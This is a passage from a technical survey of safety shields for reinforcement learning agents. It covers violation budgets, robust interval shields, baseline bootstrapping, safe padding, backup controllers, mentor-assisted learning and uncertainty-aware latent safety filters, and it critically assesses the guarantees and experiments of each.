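At each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and a new budget for every state it might reach next. A state's budget can't be lower than the worst-case risk that remains there even if the agent acts as safely as possible, which is 1 for an unsafe state. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected new budget, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no larger than the current one.

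In the chain of states from the first section, a shield that checked each step separately let the agent choose a 10% risk over a harmless action four times in a row. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes the risky action once, the failure state needs a budget of 1, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the average. This leaves a budget of 0 for the state where the agent survives, so it must choose the harmless action from then on.

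The budget also allows a more gradual treatment of untried actions. On the ledge, the worst-case risk is 0.317 for "forward" and 1 for "side". If the remaining budget is 0.4, the agent may go forward every time, or it may go to the side with a probability of up to 12%, since 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.317 is just below 0.4. The shield still treats "side" as certain to end in an accident, but it allows an occasional attempt. The thresholds in the earlier sections either allowed an action completely or blocked it.

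The budget also gets around the limit that Heck and colleagues proved for shields that see only the agent's path. In their example, a safe policy can take the disastrous action in either of two states but not both. With a violation budget, the agent must choose beforehand which state gets the allowance, which gives the shield the information it lacked. Heck and colleagues also build shields with guarantees, but those assume that the designer knows the whole decision process, including its probabilities.

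### When the guarantee holds

The main safety theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers any rule whose violations show up after finitely many steps. If every true probability lies within its range, then every policy that follows the shield satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − p in the real environment. The ranges are all correct with the confidence the designer chose, such as 95%, so the guarantee holds with the same confidence. The guarantee applies both during and after training.

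A shield can exist only if the most careful agent's worst-case risk from the starting state is no higher than p. With little data, the ranges are wide and the worst case may exceed p everywhere. For example, an agent that started on the ledge could have no shield for p = 0.2, because the lowest worst-case risk there is 0.317. The designer then has to collect more data or accept more risk.

The abstraction must also meet a condition. It must produce finitely many abstract states, and all full states that share an abstract state must have the same available actions, with each action leading to the next abstract states with the same probabilities. The two look-alike ledges violate the requirement on probabilities. Suppose "side" leads to the pit half the time on the left ledge and never on the right one, and the records contain 500 attempts from each. The merged ledge would show a success rate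 of about 75%, and Hoeffding's range would run from about 71% to 79%, which excludes the true value for both ledges. More data would only narrow the range around the wrong number, because the range accounts for chance in the data but not for false coverage.

For models learned with IOALERGIA, a more basic problem is that the formulas assume the states are fixed before the data come in, but the algorithm uses the same data to choose the states.

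Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield reduces reward only slightly once the ranges are narrow. This proof needs a stricter condition, that the sequence of abstract states and actions always determines the exact sequence of full states. An abstraction that drops nothing satisfies this condition. Their program is more cautious than the theory requires because it spreads any spare allowance evenly over the possible next states instead of searching for the best way to divide the budget.

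### Four shields in a simulator

The experiments compared four shields:

- one computed from the true probabilities, as a reference
- one computed from simple estimates, with no ranges
- a robust shield with a known graph
- a robust shield that has to learn the graph, given p_min

The three environments each had two variants. In the media-streaming task, the agent keeps a buffer of data packets from running empty, and the rule limits how often it may use the fast connection. The variant replaces the count of fast-connection uses with a danger level that rises and falls at random. The second environment is a grid of 225 cells with bombs, where one move in ten slips in another direction. In one version, the agent should avoid bombs with at least 50% probability. In the other, an agent that hits a bomb must reach medical help within ten steps and stay there for another step, with at least 99%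 probability. In the Pac-Man task, the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost with at least 95% probability, or 50% in a variant where its moves can slip. The abstraction of this task drops the coins, which could be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, and keeps 4,624 states.

All the sampling, up to 20,000 attempts at every action in every state, took place in a simulator before the agent began to learn. Both robust shields met the required safety probability wherever they could be built, but with few samples they could not always be built. In the slippery Pac-Man task, the ranges were at first too wide for any shield to satisfy the rule. The shield that had to learn the graph also needed a minimum number of samples to rule out hidden outcomes.

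The shield based on simple estimates needed no minimum number of samples and often earned high rewards, for example in Pac-Man, but it had the safety failures described in the previous section. The robust shields earned less at first but came close to the reference shield as the number of samples grew.

Each safety measurement used only 45 episodes in total. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, even 45 episodes without a violation would establish only that a policy is safe at least 92% of the time, which is too low to confirm the 99% rule in the grid task. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence for the robust shields than the experiments are. The experiments are more informative about the simple estimates, which failed repeatedly across tasks and sample sizes.

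The experiments also avoid the problem of unseen pairs by sampling every pair. The grid task uses 20,000 samples for each of its 1,125 state-action pairs, or 22.5 million moves, including every move next to a bomb. This is harmless in a simulator that can start from any state. A real-world agent would have to reach each of those states and take each dangerous action there thousands of times, with no shield to stop it. The guarantee also carries over to the real world only if the simulator's probabilities match the real ones, because the ranges describe the simulator.

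The simulator only has to cover the features relevant to safety. For Pac-Man, it needs the ghost and the walls but not the coins. If no such simulator exists, the ranges have to come from recorded experience. Galesloot and colleagues, for instance, compute them from a fixed set of records and assume a known graph. When the graph doesn't show that an action is safe and the records contain no data on it, the action's worst-case value is again close to 0.

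## Handing the decision to a trusted policy, a safety margin or a person

Completions and intervals both give an untried action a safety value, even when that value reflects only a lack of data. A designer can instead leave the value unspecified and hand the choice of action to the policy that produced the data, a controller that can return the agent to safety, or a human supervisor. A related method, safe padding, lets the agent choose but keeps it at a distance from visible hazards.

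### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

In offline reinforcement learning, the records often come from a baseline policy that was already in use. Safe policy improvement, where "safe" refers to reward rather than accidents, means using only these records to find a new policy that, with high probability, earns at least as much reward as the baseline, minus a small allowed error.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces a well-known method called SPIBB. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records and treats pairs at or below a set count as rare. The new policy must give each rare action the same probability as the baseline policy did. It gives all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated reward.

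In an example from the paper, the baseline takes three of its actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. SPIBB keeps the first at 0.1 because it is rare, and moves the second's share to the third, which has a higher estimated reward and rises to 0.7. A variant of SPIBB may also take a rare action less often than the baseline did. It drops the first action, which has a low estimated reward, and the third rises to 0.8.

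Suppose the baseline on the ledge goes forward 95% of the time and to the side 5%. The chance that 20 visits contain no attempt at "side" is about 36%. In that case, SPIBB keeps "side" at 5% without predicting where it leads. But the missing data still affects the reward estimates. Galesloot and colleagues' formula gives every outcome of an unseen action probability zero, so any reward after that action counts as zero. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) instead disables the action in the estimated model.

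If the baseline's probabilities are unknown, the designer can estimate each one from the records as the share of visits to a state in which the baseline took the action. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) prove in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that SPIBB still has performance bounds in this case. On the ledge, the estimate for "side" is 0, so the new policy never takes that action there. With an estimated baseline, SPIBB therefore blocks unseen actions in every state that the records include.

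SPIBB's weakness is that it relies most on the baseline where there is the least evidence about it. Suppose state-action pairs recorded three times or fewer count as rare, and all three recorded attempts at an action in one state ended in the pit. The new policy still takes that action as often as the baseline does, because the pair is rare.

### When the shield and the baseline disagree

Galesloot and colleagues add a shield so that the baseline no longer has to be safe. They compute the shield from the same records, using worst-case probabilities and a known transition graph. The designer must also specify which states are unsafe and which are targets. The shield permits an action if its worst-case probability of reaching a target without an accident is above 1 − θ.

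If the baseline policy sometimes takes a blocked action, the shield sets that action's probability to zero and divides the removed probability equally among the permitted actions. SPIBB then uses this shielded baseline in place of the original. It treats blocked state-action pairs like rare ones, however much data they have, so their probability stays at zero.

The equal split can make the new policy often take an action that the baseline never took. Suppose the baseline goes forward 70% of the time, waits 30% of the time and never goes to the side. The shield blocks "forward" but permits "side", because it leads only to safe states according to the graph. Each of the two permitted actions gets half of the 70%, so the shielded baseline waits 65% of the time and goes to the side 35% of the time. "Side" has no data, so SPIBB keeps it at 35% even if it earns nothing. SPIBB's guarantee about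 reward doesn't rule this out, because it now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline and not with the original.

The safety guarantee assumes that every state has at least one action above the threshold. If this holds, every permitted action meets the threshold in the real environment, with the confidence the designer chose (90% in the experiments). If no action passes, the shield permits the one closest to the threshold and any others within a small margin of it.

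As with the violation sink, this fallback can permit every action in a state that the records don't include, because they may all have values close to 0. The estimated baseline has no data for that state either and by default picks among all actions with equal probability, so the agent acts at random there.

### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. Each baseline mixed a sensible rule with random moves.

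| Benchmark | Task | States | Random share of the baseline | Rare if seen at most | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 50% | 3 times | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | keep a boat near a waterfall without going over | 26 | 95% | 7 times | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | cross a slippery 8 × 8 grid with holes | 64 | 50% | 3 times | 0.2 |
| Pac-Man | cross a 7 × 7 maze with two ghosts | 117,649 | 50% | 3 times | 0.01 |

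In each of 1,000 runs, they collected records with the baseline, computed one new policy with the shield and one without, and measured each policy's expected reward in the true environment. They reported the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst ten. They also tried the shield with a second method, DUIPI, which lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes.

With little data, the shielded versions of both methods did better on average, and their advantage was generally larger in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, policies learned from small datasets failed to reach the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded ones avoided the holes, while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods mostly reached similar rewards.

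More data unexpectedly made the shielded baseline worse in some benchmarks. The worst-case estimates become less severe as the dataset grows, so a fixed θ allows more actions. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that suited small datasets and found it hard to pick one that worked for all sizes.

The evidence on safety is indirect because it comes from rewards rather than counts of accidents. Only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a negative total means that the policy sometimes has accidents. A policy can also have accidents and still end with a positive total, as in Wet Chicken, where the boat earns a reward at every step that can outweigh an occasional fall.

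The baselines were also far from trustworthy, since at least half of their behaviour was random. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether a shield can repair a bad baseline, but they give little evidence of how much it would improve a careful one. A careful baseline would also leave different gaps in the data. With four actions and a half-random policy, every action has at least a 12.5% chance of being chosen at each visit, so few actions stay untried in states that the agent visits often. If a human operator never steers towards a cliff, the records will have no data on that action, however long they are.

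### Safe padding

An agent that can see nearby hazards doesn't need data from past accidents to avoid them. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) applies this idea in a method called safe padding. The agent starts with a rough belief about how its own actions move it, and it can see whether states within a certain radius are safe. For each action, it estimates the probability of an accident within the next few steps and rules the action out if that probability reaches a critical level.

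The calculation resembles a safety value, with one important difference. A safety value assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the first action. Safe padding assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible:

u(x, k) = the smallest Σ P(x′ | x, a) · u(x′, k − 1) among all actions a,

where u(x, k) is the lowest probability of staying safe for k steps from state x. A tile beside a pit may be perfectly safe for an agent that walks straight on, but it gets a low score because one of the available moves leads into the pit. The agent therefore keeps its distance from such tiles.

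The padding becomes less strict as the agent gains experience. On its first visit to a state, the agent looks as far ahead as it can see and may take only the action with the lowest estimated risk. With more visits, it may choose among more actions, and it eventually looks only one step ahead.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested this on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, where the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe areas. The agent initially assumed that every move succeeds, although only 85% reliably did. Without the padding, 36.48% of 500 training episodes ended in an unsafe state. With it, none did, and the agent learned the task in 170 episodes instead of 500. In a Pac-Man game with more than 80,000 states, the padding reduced the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77%.

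A rough belief about movement was therefore enough to prevent many accidents. But the perfect score on the grid was partly due to the settings. Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately chose a critical level of 0.82, close to the 85% success rate of moves, and a viewing radius close to the size of the bridge gap. They advise more conservative values when the environment is unknown.

Because of this pessimism, the padding often left no safe action in Waga and colleagues' experiments, and so gave no protection. For example, every tile on a narrow path between two drops counts as unsafe.

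Waga and colleagues also used safe padding without prior knowledge of the environment, which makes the problem worse. Hasanbeig and colleagues estimate the probability of each outcome by dividing its counter by the counter for the state-action pair. Before the first attempt, these counters are 0 and 1, so every outcome has an estimated probability of 0. Unless the designer supplies a prior belief, the action's estimated accident risk is then 1 − 0 = 1, and safe padding treats an untried action exactly as the violation sink does.

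### A guaranteed way back

A backup controller lets the agent try something uncertain as long as it can still return to safety afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced a version for robots that needs a backup policy and an invariant set in advance. The backup policy can be much simpler than the learned one. The invariant set is a group of safe states that the robot never leaves while it follows the backup policy. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the robot from there into the invariant set within a fixed number of steps and without an accident.

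*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the procedure at each step:

1. Predict the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
2. Check whether that state is recoverable.
3. If it is, take the action. Otherwise, let the backup act.

If the robot starts in a recoverable state, it stays in recoverable states. Either the check has confirmed that the next state is recoverable, or the robot follows a backup that already works from its current state. The learned policy can be an unverified neural network, because the proof depends only on the backup and the predictions.

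*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) gives the example of a robot that counts as recoverable if it can safely brake to a stop. Suppose the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and needs half a metre to stop. It travels at most 0.2 metres before it can brake, whatever an untested steering command does. If there are no obstacles within 0.7 metres, the shield can permit the command without any data on it, as long as the limit on the robot's travel holds and the brakes work.

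On the ledge, the untested action "side" may lead straight into the pit, and no backup controller can undo the fall. Backup controllers therefore suit untested actions whose effects build up gradually, but help much less where a single step can be fatal.

A backup learned from the same records as the agent's model can also have gaps, for example if the robot has braked only on dry floors. The backup takes only one action in each state, so it needs data on fewer state-action pairs than a full model does, a quarter as many if each state has four actions. But it needs good data on that action in every state it might pass through, including states near danger that a cautious agent seldom visits.

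Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, note that earlier versions assumed a known environment, usually one without randomness, or took shortcuts that broke the safety guarantee. They instead learn how the system moves with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The shield permits the learned policy's action only if the backup policy would succeed with high enough probability given that uncertainty.

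Their guarantee covers a whole run by adding up the risk allowed at each step. If the designer accepts a total risk of 5% over 1,000 steps, each step may have a risk of only 0.005%. The designer still needs a backup policy and its invariant set before learning starts, and the system has to start inside that set. The designer also needs to know how large outside disturbances can get.

A correct backup can still stop the agent from making progress. Suppose the backup stops the robot in front of a doorway because the state beyond it is not recoverable. If the learned policy keeps proposing the doorway, the backup keeps the robot where it is. The robot stays safe but never finishes its task unless the policy learns another route or somebody supplies a better backup.

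### Asking a mentor

An agent without prior knowledge or outside help has no safe way to learn what an action does if the effects may be permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent cannot tell beforehand which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

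An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), therefore gives the agent a mentor, such as a human driver in a self-driving car. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The aim is for the agent's probability of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the agent asks less and less often.

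The agent has to generalise from the answers it gets. The paper assumes that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step after action a. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′, the assumption is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

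The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. It draws a proposed action from these candidates, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The agent also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights up to date.

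This test applies to the situation and the action together, much like the search for unseen pairs. An agent may have asked for help on many similar ledges, but if the mentor always went forward, the agent still asks before going to the side. The mentor may well answer "forward" again, and the agent then gets past the ledge safely without learning what going to the side does.

### How many questions

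Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The right action might switch between countless small regions, so the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one region to choose an action in the next.

Their positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. With n features describing each situation and T steps in total, the number of questions grows roughly as

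T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

leaving out logarithms and constant factors. The gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls very slowly. For a million steps, the formula gives 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. The 2025 paper improves the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2), which lowers these figures to about 32,000 and 530,000. It also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Its authors consider the algorithm not ready for practical use and suggest starting from existing records, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

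Questions to the mentor are easier to limit when the shield is built on a finite model. If the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state, the agent never has to ask more than once per state. On Frozen Lake that would be at most 64 questions. But this works only if the abstraction separates states that need different actions. Otherwise false coverage returns, and the shield applies advice given on one of the two look-alike ledges to the other. The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

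### Late and mistaken answers

Both papers measure the agent against the mentor, so their guarantees mean little if the mentor is poor. Even a mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. The agent also reuses the mentor's answers in similar situations, so it can repeat a single piece of bad advice many times without asking again.

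In these models, the mentor answers before anything else happens. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if its driver takes two seconds to respond. The agent therefore still needs a backup controller to keep the car safe while it waits, even if the driver never answers.

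## Shields built on neural networks and continuous states

A designer can hand untested actions to a backup controller or a mentor only if the shield can identify which actions are untested. In a model with finitely many states, the shield can identify them by counting how often each action was tried in each state. If the agent's position is a real number, or its observation is a camera image, almost every count is zero. For example, an agent that has gone to the side from a point 312 millimetres along the ledge has no data on going to the side from 313 millimetres. The shield would therefore block nearly every action if it treated all untested state-action pairs as violations, and almost none if it treated them all as harmless.

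In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (2024), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues tested a table-based shield on a simulated car with about 32 distance readings and found that it never activated during training in any of the tasks. The table stored state-action pairs that had ended in a crash, rounded to one decimal place, and the shield blocked any pair that came up again. Each reading lies between 0 and 1, so it has 11 possible values after rounding, which makes about 2 × 10³³ combinations of readings.

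A shield for continuous states therefore has to judge whether a new pair is close enough to recorded ones for their outcomes to apply.

### Dividing the space into cells

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, keep a finite model but derive it from learned predictions instead of counts. For each action, they fit a Gaussian process to recorded steps. It predicts the next state from the current one, with an uncertainty σ(x) that is small near the data and grows further away. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error at a point x, in each dimension, is at most

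σ(x) · √(B² − γ) + √(½ · λ(x) · ln(2/δ)).

The designer supplies B, a limit on how complicated the true dynamics can be. The data already account for a part γ of B². The term λ(x) reflects the noise in nearby data, and this noise must be bounded.

The program then divides the state space into cells. For each cell and action, it works out where the agent could land from any point in the cell and widens that area by the noise and the error bound. It then compares the widened area with the other cells to get a range for the probability of reaching each one. The ranges in the resulting interval model account for noise, learning error and the width of the cells.

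Suppose the cells are 10 centimetres wide and an action shifts the whole cell along without stretching it. With an error margin of 2 centimetres on each side, the landing area is 14 centimetres wide and touches two or three cells. Far from the data, the margin might be 30 centimetres, so the landing area would touch at least seven cells. If one of those cells contains the pit, the worst case is that the agent lands there, which is the same outcome the violation sink would give. If none of them contains the pit, the shield can permit the action even though nobody has tried it nearby.

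The error bound holds only if B is large enough, and the neural network makes B hard to choose. Reed and Lahijanian use deep kernel learning, in which a network transforms the state before the Gaussian process compares it with the data. If the network maps two different situations to almost the same point, data on one will make σ small for the other, and B must then be large enough to allow for the difference between them.

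To compute the shield, the algorithm finds each action's highest possible probability of leading to a violation, given any choices the agent could make among the actions still permitted. It removes each action for which this probability reaches the limit p, unless it is the safest one left, and then repeats the calculation. Unlike a safety value, this probability includes risks that the agent might choose to take later. In the chain of four 10% risks from the first section, the algorithm with p = 0.15 removes the risky action from the first three states and keeps it in the last, so the total risk cannot exceed 10%.

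Reed and Lahijanian first tested the method on a simulated two-dimensional system, using p = 0.05 and 1,000 recorded steps per action. From a million random starting points, the shielded system stayed safe for all 1,000 steps of every run.

Their second test was a satellite that chooses every minute between pointing at the sun, sending data, slowing its reaction wheels and 32 imaging modes. The model had six features, including battery charge and wheel speed, and 51,450 cells. It took 17 hours to build. The shield could guarantee two more safe steps from 59.6% of the cells, and in 20.4% it found no action with that guarantee. In simulations of ten orbits, all 1,000 satellites that picked at random from the actions the shield permitted survived, while all those without a shield failed. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, this result puts the survival rate above 99.6%. But when Reed and Lahijanian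 required safety for all time instead of two steps, the algorithm found no safe action. They suspect that the six features leave out too much, such as the direction in which the wheels spin.

The number of cells limits what this approach can handle. The satellite's 51,450 cells are only about six per dimension, and halving their width would multiply the number by 64. The car's 32 readings would need over four billion cells even with two levels per reading. Gaussian processes also slow down as dimensions are added, and Goodall and Belardinelli mention 20 dimensions as a rough limit for their recovery-based shield.

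### Voting by the nearest examples

Bethell and colleagues use neither cells nor predictions. Their shield, ADVICE, classifies a pair by looking at the most similar recorded pairs:

1. The agent trains without a shield for 1,000 episodes.
2. A program labels a pair unsafe if it led directly to a crash, and safe if it led directly to the goal or was the first of its episode. It discards all others.
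3. A neural network learns to turn each pair into two numbers, so that pairs with the same label lie close together and pairs with different labels lie far apart.
4. For a new pair, the shield finds the five nearest labelled pairs and permits the action if at least K of them are safe.
5. Otherwise, the shield tries a range of alternatives and picks the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass. If none passes, the agent's original action goes ahead.

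K starts at 4 and can vary between 3 and 5. After every episode, the program compares the share of crashes in the last three episodes with the share in the last 25, and raises K if the recent share is more than one standard deviation higher. For example, if 5 of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash, the share is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The recent share must then exceed 0.6, so two crashes in the last three episodes are enough to raise K and make the shield stricter.

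In navigation tasks with five runs each, ADVICE roughly halved the number of crashes compared with other methods that need no prior knowledge. The main comparison covers only episodes 1,000 to 2,000, so it leaves out crashes from the unshielded phase. Adjusting K may not have contributed much, since violations stayed between 50 and 58 per 1,000 episodes when Bethell and colleagues varied the lengths of the two windows.

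ADVICE has no cutoff for unfamiliarity. It classifies a new pair by the five nearest pairs, even if they are nothing like it, and an action can go ahead just because no alternative looks better. Bethell and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong classification is at most exp(−γ²/2σ²), where γ is the gap between the safe and unsafe groups and σ² is the variance of random noise in a pair's position. The proof assumes that this noise is the only error in where the network places a new pair, and that assumption is least certain for unfamiliar pairs.

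The labels also limit how early the shield can step in. A car may be going too fast to stop several steps before it crashes, but step 2 discards all the pairs from those steps except the last.

### Looking ahead in a latent model

To foresee such a crash from camera images, a shield needs a model that can predict several steps ahead. A world model is a neural network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how actions change it. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) introduced latent shielding, which uses this learned compression instead of an abstraction supplied by a designer.

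Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) developed the idea further in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent proposes an action, their shield uses the world model to generate 512 futures that begin with that action and then follow the agent's policy. Each future is 15 steps long, and other networks estimate the danger from there up to step 30. The shield permits the action if at least 99% of the futures are free of violations, so up to five can contain one. Otherwise, a backup policy trained in the same world model to avoid violations takes over.

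Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimated probability is close to the true one if the world model is accurate enough in every state. With their settings, the model's one-step prediction of any event's probability may be off by at most 0.003. They give a formula for how much data this takes when the model consists of simple counts. For 95% confidence in a single state on a grid with four actions and four possible next cells, the formula requires more than 11 million attempts at each action the policy is likely to take. They acknowledge that requiring this accuracy in every state is a strong condition, and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety.

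A single unseen state-action pair can break this condition without any sign of it in the shield, because a neural network returns a prediction for any input. The network's extrapolation then acts as the completion, although no designer chose it.

The shield still reduced violations in all five Atari games where Goodall and Belardinelli tested it, compared with the same learning algorithm without a shield. The reduction ranged from 21% in the driving game Enduro to 97% in KungFuMaster. They ran each game only once. In Enduro, an unshielded algorithm without a world model committed fewer violations than the shielded agent. They also note that there are few guarantees early in training, when the world model and the backup policy have learned little. A later paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), extends the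 method to continuous environments.

The compression can also cause false coverage. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe state and an unsafe one share a latent state, the shield has to treat them alike. Designers can reduce this risk by training the world model with safety labels, or by training a separate network on the labels alone.

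### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The map had two forbidden zones, and the data did not include the car entering one of them. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that zone, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere on the map, in effect treating the unseen action as harmless.

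The UNISafe method adds a score for unfamiliarity. Five or ten small networks, each with different starting weights, learn to predict the next latent state and how random it is. The score u for a state-action pair is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same fifty-fifty chance of a fall, the outcome is random but familiar, and u is zero because the two entropies are equal. If half of them predict a fall and the other half predict none, u is high because the combined prediction is more spread out than the individual ones.

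A separate network computes a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent state z is a known failure. UNISafe replaces it with

the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ · (ε − u),

where ε is the cutoff for unfamiliarity and κ is a positive scaling factor. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the step leading to it was too unfamiliar. The shield then calculates a value V for each state:

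V(z) = the smaller of the margin at z and the largest V(z′) among the available actions,

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the worst margin the agent will meet if it acts as safely as it can. If V is too low after the proposed action, a fallback policy takes over.

This is the continuous counterpart of the violation sink and MOReL's halting state, and its conservative effect spreads to earlier states in the same way.

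It matters that u depends on the state and action together, because the car that jumped to safety ended up in a familiar state, and a check on the predicted state alone would not have raised an alarm. In a test with a forbidden zone missing from the data, one shield measured only how common the predicted state was and detected 56% of the unsafe states. A version that assessed the state and action together detected 87%, and UNISafe detected 95%.

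### Setting the cutoff

The data contain no unfamiliar pairs on which to calibrate ε, so Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, which needs only familiar ones. They set aside some recorded trajectories before training and compute u for every step in them. For each trajectory, they find the value of u that only a small fraction of its steps, such as 10%, exceed. They then sort these values and choose a high one as ε. With 99 trajectories and an allowed error of 5%, ε would be the 95th smallest value.

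If a new trajectory comes from the same source as these 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when all the scores are sorted. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying within the cutoff, and when it does, at most 10% of the trajectory's steps raise an alarm. Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories because successive steps depend on each other, so the same argument would not hold for single steps.

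This guarantee limits only false alarms, not the number of dangerous pairs that score below the cutoff. It may also fail once the shield is running, because recovery actions can take the agent to states that the calibration trajectories never visited. The new trajectories then no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories.

Seo and colleagues varied the cutoff in the test with the missing zone. With the calibrated cutoff, the method correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the cutoff by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the figure for safe states to 85%. The test favoured the method because the data left out the forbidden zone, so the unfamiliar states were nearly the same as the unsafe ones.

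In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The training data consisted of 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories, and the results are from 1,000 random starting positions.

| What the shield counts as failure | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
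| Known failures and high u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the unfamiliarity score cut failures by a third, but the shield overrode more than five times as many actions. The last version, which did not separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures but left far more attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse on a real robot playing Jenga. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than a shield that covered only the recorded failures.

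### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement between networks reveals an error only if they make different errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's score stayed below its cutoff until the car hit an obstacle. Across the map, the score was about the same inside the zone as outside. The networks had all learned from the same data, in which the car always moved at normal speed, so they agreed on a wrong prediction.

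The shield had data on these pairs, but the environment had changed since the data was collected, so no completion would have helped. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields on simulated diabetes patients who differ from those in training. It warns against relying too heavily on a shield whose model may fail under disturbances it does not include.

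Networks can also be confidently wrong in states that really are unfamiliar. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started world models from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks and had them predict up to 50 steps ahead. Models that work directly with positions and speeds tend to become unstable from such states, and their networks increasingly disagree. The latent models' predictions instead drifted back towards situations common in training. The networks then agreed again, although the predictions were still far from what would have happened. Berger and colleagues call their pictures of this drift observations rather than definitive findings.

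A shield that looks many steps ahead could therefore predict that a dangerous action leads back to familiar, safe states. UNISafe is partly protected because V keeps the worst margin along the predicted path. If the first unfamiliar step scores above the cutoff, agreement at later steps does not cancel the alarm. But if that step scores just below the cutoff, the later steps may look even safer.

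*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing how likely a step is forwards and in reverse helps detect anomalies. The comparison gave no advantage, and using only the forward prediction detected anomalies sooner. According to the paper, even a useful alarm cannot guarantee safety, because it can miss a dangerous action, and operators learn to ignore it if false alarms are frequent.

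### Measuring the error directly

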